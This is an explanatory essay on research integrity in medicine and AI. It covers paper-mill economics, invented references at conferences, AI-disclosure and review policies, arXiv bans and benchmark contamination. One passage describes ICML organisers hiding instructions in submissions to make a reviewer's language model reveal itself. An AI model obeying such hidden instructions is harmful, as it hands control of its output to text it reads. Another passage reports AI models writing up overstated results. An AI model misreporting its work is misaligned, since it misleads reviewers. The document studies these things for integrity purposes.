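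Deindexing affects authors' choices even more directly. Web of Science removed the *International Journal of Environmental Research and Public Health* in early 2023, saying that its content had strayed from its subject. The journal published about 17,000 papers in 2022 and fewer than 2,000 in 2024. Many authors evidently cared more about the index than the journal. Paper mills can move to journals that are still indexed, as ARDA's changing list showed, so deindexing works best when employers stop treating indexing as proof of quality.

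### Three papers or one audited paper

Suppose a hospital now requires three indexed papers for promotion and is considering a rule that requires only one but audits its data. The comparison uses these invented assumptions, apart from the price:

- Meeting the publication condition is worth $17,000 to the candidate, about half the $34,300 in the earlier example, to allow for Chinese prices.
- A slot costs $788 and has a 90% chance of leading to a published paper.
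- Punishment costs the candidate $50,000.
- Without an audit, each bought paper has an independent 3% chance of leading to punishment.
- An audit takes place before promotion and catches 60% of bought papers. Later detection is left out.

| Rule | Cost of slots | Chance of meeting the condition | Chance of punishment | Expected gain from buying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three papers, no audit | $2,364 | 73% | 9% | $5,700 |
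| One paper, no audit | $788 | 90% | 3% | $13,000 |
| One paper, audited | $788 | 36% | 54% | −$21,700 |

If the hospital cut the quota from three papers to one without adding an audit, fewer doctors might need to buy papers, since more of them could write one honest paper than three. But those who still bought, such as doctors who can't do research, would find cheating easier and more profitable, because they would pay less and run less risk.

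With the audit, buying stops being profitable once auditors catch about 24% of bought papers. If they catch 60% of the bought papers they examine, the hospital could remove the profit by auditing slightly more than 40% of candidates at random. The threshold depends on the punishment, and if a candidate who fails the audit only misses the promotion, auditors would have to catch about 95% of bought papers.

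A free AI-generated paper would raise the 24% only to about 25%. AI would do more harm by helping candidates invent convincing data. If it cut the auditors' success rate from 60% to 20%, buying would again bring an expected $2,500. Auditors would need to check patients against the hospital's own system and ask the candidate to explain the analysis, which could also expose someone who bought a place on a genuine study.

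Auditing candidates and requiring fewer papers could save far more time than the audits take. If each audit takes 20 hours, auditing 100 candidates takes 2,000 hours, whereas looking up their papers in a database might take 50. But if 80 of the candidates are honest and each paper takes them 200 hours, writing one paper instead of three saves them 32,000 hours in total. The audit looks expensive because the hospital has to pay for it, while much of the time saved is probably in evenings and weekends that never appear in the hospital's accounts.

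Auditors will make mistakes too. If they wrongly fail 2% of honest papers, that would affect one or two of those 80 candidates, and a second team should therefore examine every failure before the hospital punishes anyone. A candidate with $17,000 at stake could also afford to bribe an auditor, so the hospital should use auditors from other institutions and assign them by lottery after the candidates submit their papers.

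## Applying the lessons to how AI research is evaluated

Like doctors who publish research, AI researchers work under rules that reward things people can count, such as accepted papers, citations and test scores. A hospital can compare a doctor's data with its own patient records, but most AI research involves no patients. It also usually appears at conferences instead of in journals.

### What earns credit

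ICLR is one of the three largest machine learning conferences, along with NeurIPS and ICML. In explaining its 2027 submission rules, it acknowledges that institutions use paper acceptances to help allocate jobs, tenure, grant money and computing power, because the value of research may take years to emerge.

| Conference | Submissions | Accepted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 5,290 | 24.5% |
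| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 5,355 | 27.4% |
| ICML 2026 | 24,661 | 6,552 | 26.6% |

NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that submissions had more than doubled from 9,467 in 2020. The figures for the other two conferences come from ICLR (2026) and ICML (2026). In *NeurIPS 2026*, Sokolov and Kogan (2026) count 7,896 main-track papers at that year's conference, about 50% more than the year before. Their ICML figure is 200 below ICML's own, so their NeurIPS count may also be slightly off.

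ICLR's 27.4% acceptance rate is based on a total that includes 5,042 papers withdrawn before a decision. Of the 13,763 papers that received a decision, ICLR accepted 39%. Anyone comparing acceptance rates across conferences needs to check which submissions each conference includes in its total.

The conferences take submissions at different times of year, so an author can send a rejected paper to the next one. If each attempt had an independent 27% chance of success, three attempts would give a 61% chance of at least one acceptance. Weak papers must do worse than that, but repeated attempts still improve their odds, so someone who can generate papers with little effort has a reason to keep submitting them.

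### Invented references in accepted papers

Reviewers at AI and computing conferences have let through references to works that don't exist.

| Conferences | Papers checked | Papers with an invented reference | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2024 | 7,236 | 20 | 0.28% |
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2025 | 10,606 | 275 | 2.59% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 4,841 | 53 | 1.1% |
| Four high-performance computing conferences, 2025 | 353 | 13 | 3.7% |

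In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) extracted about 740,000 references from papers at three language-processing conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP. They kept the references that mentioned one of these conferences or arXiv, a free website where researchers post papers before peer review. Software then searched databases for the cited titles and flagged 4,104 references with no close match, in 2,950 papers.

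When the researchers looked for the flagged works by hand, they confirmed an invented reference in only 295 of those papers. They found one in 5% of papers with a single flagged reference and 61% of papers with four. A conference that rejected every flagged paper would therefore mostly reject honest ones. The count of 295 is a minimum because the researchers left out most references to other journals and conferences.

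The NeurIPS figures come from a scan by GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection tools. Its staff checked each reference that the software couldn't find and counted 100 invented ones, according to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026). Three to five reviewers had assessed each paper under the conference's standard process.

In *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026) compared papers from 2021 and 2025 at the same four conferences. Their software, which uses no AI, looked for exact matches in several databases and left about five to ten references per paper to check by hand. They found no invented references in the 2021 papers, but 38 references in the 2025 papers had titles that didn't exist at the stated location. Some were reworded titles of real papers, so 3.7% may be slightly too high a figure for entirely invented works. In one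 paper, over half the references had one of these faults.

Invented references appear to be more common in AI than in medicine. The NeurIPS scan found about 207 per 10,000 papers, while Topaz's team found 56.9 per 10,000 biomedical papers in early 2026. The two teams used different methods, though, so the real gap could be smaller.

Conferences receive more of these references than they publish. *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) reports that GPTZero also screened more than 700,000 references in submissions to ICLR 2026 and flagged 9,000 for manual checking. About 1,000 manuscripts, roughly 5%, contained a flagged reference. Bienz and colleagues cite an earlier report that 60 of 300 sampled ICLR submissions (20%) contained an AI hallucination. That rate looks too high for the conference as a whole, since only about 5% of manuscripts had even a flagged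 reference. The sample may have been unusual, or the report may have counted other kinds of error.

Bienz and colleagues couldn't get a newer version of ChatGPT to produce a completely invented reference, and they expect such references to disappear as models improve. The latest counts don't show this yet. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that the number at SIGCSE TS, a computing education conference, rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. If Bienz and colleagues are right, conferences will lose an easy warning sign while authors continue to submit text they haven't checked.

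### What an invented reference proves

An invented reference shows that none of the authors properly checked that part of the bibliography, but not that anybody made up an experiment. A researcher can run a careful study and then ask a chatbot to format the references an hour before the deadline. Authors can also copy an invented reference that somebody else's mistake put into Google Scholar or a reference manager.

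Naddaf and Quill describe a paper on carbon emissions from dental practices that cited a nonexistent *Nature* article attributed to Guillaume Cabanac, who helped identify tortured phrases. A coauthor said that ChatGPT had suggested the reference, that it had been included by mistake during drafting, and that it didn't affect the conclusions. The journal replaced the reference with a real preprint by Cabanac.

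In a literature review, however, the references can be the data, so inventing them can amount to fabricating results. Chris Graf, Springer Nature's research integrity director, told Naddaf and Quill that invented references more often reflect wider problems with a paper. That is plausible, because someone who didn't check the bibliography may not have checked the code either. But none of the conference studies reran any experiments. A good test would be to rerun the code from 100 papers with invented references and 100 similar papers without them.

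### Disclosing AI in writing

ICLR's rules for 2027 allow authors to use AI but require a statement about it in every paper. The *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires authors to disclose AI help with hypotheses, experimental design, proofs, translation and interpreting results, among other things. It only recommends disclosing help with drafting text, editing code, finding literature or formatting references. Authors therefore don't have to disclose the uses most likely to produce invented references.

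Authors are responsible for whatever a model writes, and ICLR may reject a paper over a substantial falsehood. At ICLR 2026, at least three people examined each paper with flagged references. The organisers rejected papers confirmed to contain invented references, but authors could appeal.

*Generative AI in Publishing* (Yan, Glickman and colleagues, 2026) describes a panel where statistics editors disagreed about disclosure. Paul Albert of *Statistics in Medicine* wanted authors to disclose AI help at every level, so readers could tell which ideas came from a person. Minge Xie, a former editor of *The American Statistician*, argued that journals can't police AI use and should judge the work on its merits. An audience member had consulted many models in about a hundred exchanges and could no longer tell which model had contributed what.

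The findings of Bienz and colleagues support Xie's point about enforcement. All four conferences they studied required authors to acknowledge AI use, yet no paper acknowledged using it for references. Conferences can still use disclosure rules to learn how honest authors work, but can't rely on them to find dishonest ones.

### AI in peer review

*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found that AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of deliberately unsound papers in tests with models from 2025.

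*Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) explains that some researchers think AI could improve peer review, while others see it as a grave danger. ICML 2026 therefore used two policies, one that prohibited AI in reviewing and one that let reviewers use it to understand a paper and polish their reviews. Authors had a say in which policy applied to their papers. This partly answers the objection of Yulin Hswen, a medical journal editor on the statistics panel, that reviewers shouldn't upload authors' unpublished work without permission.

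To enforce the ban, the organisers hid instructions in the submitted files that would make a language model include certain phrases in its review. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that the organisers caught 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI, and rejected 497 papers for which they were the designated reviewers. These reviewers had written 795 offending reviews, about 1% of the total. The real number of violations must be higher, because the organisers said their method might catch only the most careless users.

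A false accusation was unlikely, since a person checked every case and the organisers didn't apply the ban to anyone who strongly preferred to use AI. But a rejected paper's co-authors lost their chance of publication because of one colleague's review of somebody else's work. The organisers also didn't judge whether the offending reviews were any good.

ICLR 2026 paid more attention to the quality of reviews. It ran two AI detectors on every review and told the area chairs, who oversee groups of papers, which reviews both detectors had flagged as entirely AI-written. The chairs took this into account when deciding whether a review was poor. This approach is fairer to reviewers who used AI to improve their English, but it relies on busy chairs to notice when a fluent review misunderstands the paper.

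### Limits on submissions

For 2027, ICLR limits each author to 20 submissions. Each author can also have only one submission where no author has published before at a recognised AI conference or journal. If authors exceed either limit, ICLR randomly rejects papers until they comply. AISTATS, a smaller conference, allows 12 submissions per author and three for newcomers.

The limit of 20 will affect very few people, since fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded it in 2026 and none had more than 20 papers accepted. The limit on newcomers matters more, because about 20% of submissions in 2026 had no author qualified to review. ICLR accepted these at about half the rate of papers with an author on its reviewing committee, even excluding those rejected without a full review.

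ICLR argues that the limits protect scarce reviewing time but admits they will hurt some good researchers. Someone with a strong record in another field may count as a newcomer, and a junior researcher may have several good papers that earlier reviewers treated badly.

The newcomer limit also creates a reason to trade authorship. A newcomer with three papers can submit only one alone, but could submit all three by adding a qualified coauthor to the other two. ICLR acknowledges that qualified researchers might offer "gift authorships" on work to which they contributed nothing. Newcomers would then have a reason to pay someone to join their author list, whereas usually the person joining pays. The limit of 20 restricts how often anyone could do this at one conference, but they could do it again at the next.

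ICML took a different approach to authors who divide one idea into many papers, requiring an author's related submissions to cite and discuss one another (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*). Reviewers can then see how little each one adds. However, if five such papers are published and each cites the other four, the author gets an h-index of 4 without a citation from anyone else. Employers who use the h-index should therefore exclude self-citations.

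Under ICML's harshest penalty, if a paper involves abuse such as collusion or low-quality AI-generated content, the organisers may reject every submission by any of its authors, including a group leader who knew nothing about the problem. This gives leaders a strong reason to read the papers that carry their names. But if a leader has 15 submissions and one student cheats, the students on the other 14 can have their papers rejected too. A conference that imposes such wide penalties should at least offer an appeal.

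ICML has since announced changes for its next conference (Huang, Mairal and colleagues, *New Peer Review Policies for ICML 2027*), so organisers who want to copy its rules should check the latest version.

### arXiv's bans

arXiv doesn't carry out peer review, but a paper posted there can attract citations and attention within days. In May 2026, its computer science chair, Thomas Dietterich, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check a model's output. Invented references count, as do leftover remarks from a chatbot. Dietterich said such evidence means "we can't trust anything in the paper", as Research Information reported.

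Dietterich also said that after the ban, authors would have to get each paper accepted by a reputable peer-reviewed venue before posting it. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, later described a milder practice to CERN Courier (2026). Authors can ask for reinstatement after the year-long ban. Only some will need peer review before posting, and that requirement typically ends after three peer-reviewed papers.

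The case for the ban is that arXiv's staff and volunteer moderators are overloaded, while authors can check their own references fairly quickly (40 minutes for a list of 40, at one minute each). But Sakai and colleagues argue that an invented reference shouldn't lead to an immediate penalty, because authors may have copied it from a source they had reason to trust. They would rather give authors tools for checking papers before submission. Integrity experts also doubted that arXiv could police the rule at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

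arXiv typically holds all coauthors responsible, unless somebody added them without their consent. One person's careless formatting could therefore get a whole team banned for a year, whereas at ICLR the team would lose one submission and could correct the reference before trying elsewhere. A short warning for a single invented reference, with the ban reserved for repeated or extensive problems, would match the evidence better.

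An earlier arXiv rule, in place since October 2025, requires review articles and position papers in computer science to pass peer review before they are posted, according to *Attention Authors* (2025). The Decoder reported that AI had made such papers very easy to mass-produce and that arXiv lacked the resources to check their quality. The rule saves moderators' time, but it delays arguments about a field that changes every month. It also relies on the same kind of peer review that missed the invented references at NeurIPS.

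### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems for comparing AI systems. A high score can help a company attract customers and investors, or help a researcher get a paper accepted. These rewards should make the score less informative, according to Goodhart's law.

A developer who tests many versions of a model and reports the best score can raise that score without improving the model. Suppose a lab has 20 equally good versions, each with an independent 70% chance of solving each of 500 problems. Their average score will be about 70%, but the best of the 20 will typically score about 74%. If the lab publishes only that result, readers will see an improvement that came from luck. Researchers who write formulaic papers benefit from luck in much the same way.

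Test problems can also end up in a model's training data. If the model has memorised the answers to 10% of them and solves 70% of the rest, it will score 73%. The overlap can be accidental, because developers collect huge amounts of text from the public web, where benchmark problems circulate. An inflated score, like an invented reference, doesn't by itself show what anyone intended.

SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real software bugs, suffered from this problem. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. These two flaws can reinforce each other, because a model that solves a problem in its own way may fail a faulty test, while one that remembers the original programmer's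 solution will pass. OpenAI had helped create this version of the benchmark, so its criticism is more persuasive than a complaint from a company that had only scored badly on it.

AI can also exaggerate results when it writes the paper. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) describes an experiment in which two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. One achieved 15% of the human method's gain and the other 2%, but their write-ups overstated the results. The experiment was too small to show how often models exaggerate, but it shows how researchers who never meant to deceive anyone could send reviewers a misleading paper if they submitted a model's account without comparing it with the results.

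### Which lessons carry over from medicine

Other people can often rerun an AI experiment, which is the biggest difference from medicine. A reviewer with the code and data can check whether a program produces the published number, whereas nobody can repeat a 2019 operation on the same patients. Conferences make limited use of this advantage. ICLR encourages authors to submit code but doesn't require reviewers to look at it.

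Rerunning code won't show whether the authors tried 20 versions and reported only one, or compared their method with a badly configured rival. Retraining a large model may also cost too much. In that case, a reviewer can ask for the trained model and repeat only the final test, which is usually much cheaper.

No comparable market in authorship has come to light at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, but the trade that Pirelli found at IEEE conferences makes it risky to assume that none exists. However, ICLR doesn't allow new authors after the abstract deadline, and ICML allows changes only in exceptional circumstances, so a seller can't offer a place on a paper that one of these conferences has already accepted.

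This makes a purchase much less attractive. In the earlier example, lowering the chance of acceptance from 90% to 27% reduces the break-even chance of punishment from 7.4% to about 1.1%. But a paper at a leading conference could be worth far more than the $5,000 in that example. If it were worth $50,000 because it led to a well-paid job, the break-even chance would rise to about 25%.

There is better evidence of attempts to influence reviewers. NeurIPS says in its 2026 handbook that a small number of reviewers have bid deceptively for the papers they wanted to review. When someone leaked the identities of many ICLR 2026 authors and reviewers, the organisers immediately began to receive reports of attempted collusion, threats and harassment. They restored the scores from before the discussion period and assigned new area chairs. Like journals, conference organisers need to check who handled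 a paper as well as what it contains.

Conferences also punish people faster than hospitals do, often within months instead of years, but the penalty is often small because the authors can submit the paper elsewhere.

### Checks for an organiser or funder

Anyone who uses these results to award a prize, a job or a grant can start with four questions.

| What does the rule reward? | What does it cost to fake? | Who verifies it now? | What should they sample? |
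|---|---|---|---|
| An accepted paper | Little for the text, more for code that runs | Reviewers, who may not open the code | Randomly chosen accepted papers and every prize candidate |
| Citations | Very little if authors cite themselves or one another | Databases, which count citations automatically | The sources of a candidate's citations |
| A benchmark score | The computing time for extra attempts, or almost nothing if the answers are public | Often the developer | New problems that the developer hasn't seen |
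| A place in an author list | A favour or a fee | Often nobody | Interviews about what each finalist did |

A conference could rerun the code from a random sample of accepted papers, much as a hospital could audit its doctors' data. Suppose ICLR had checked 100 of its 5,355 accepted papers and five had failed. The true failure rate would probably be between about 2% and 11%, an imprecise estimate but far better than none. If each check took 20 hours, all 100 would take 2,000 hours. That is less than 1% of the roughly 228,000 hours spent on ICLR's 76,139 reviews, assuming three hours per review.

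When a check fails, the organiser should first talk to the authors, because a missing file or a different software version can stop code from running even when there was no misconduct. The organiser should also publish how many papers it checked and how many problems it confirmed. ICLR declined to tell Naddaf and Quill exactly how many submissions it had rejected for invented references, which makes it harder for other conferences to learn from its work.

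For benchmarks, a funder can ask an independent group to write new problems, keep them private and run the tests. The funder can also require developers to state in advance which version they will submit, so that they can't pick whichever one scored highest by luck. Private problems become less useful if the same developers test against them repeatedly, because each score reveals a little about what works. The group needs to limit the number of attempts and replace the problems regularly.

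A random sample of 100 papers is better for measuring the problem than for deterring it. Each accepted paper would have only a 1.9% chance of selection, so even if the checks caught every fake, the penalty would have to be more than 50 times the value of the paper to make cheating unprofitable. An employer can deter cheating much more effectively because it has far fewer people to check. If it shortlists five candidates, asks each to choose their best paper and spends 20 hours rerunning the code for each one, the checks take 100 hours and every finalist knows that someone will check their work.
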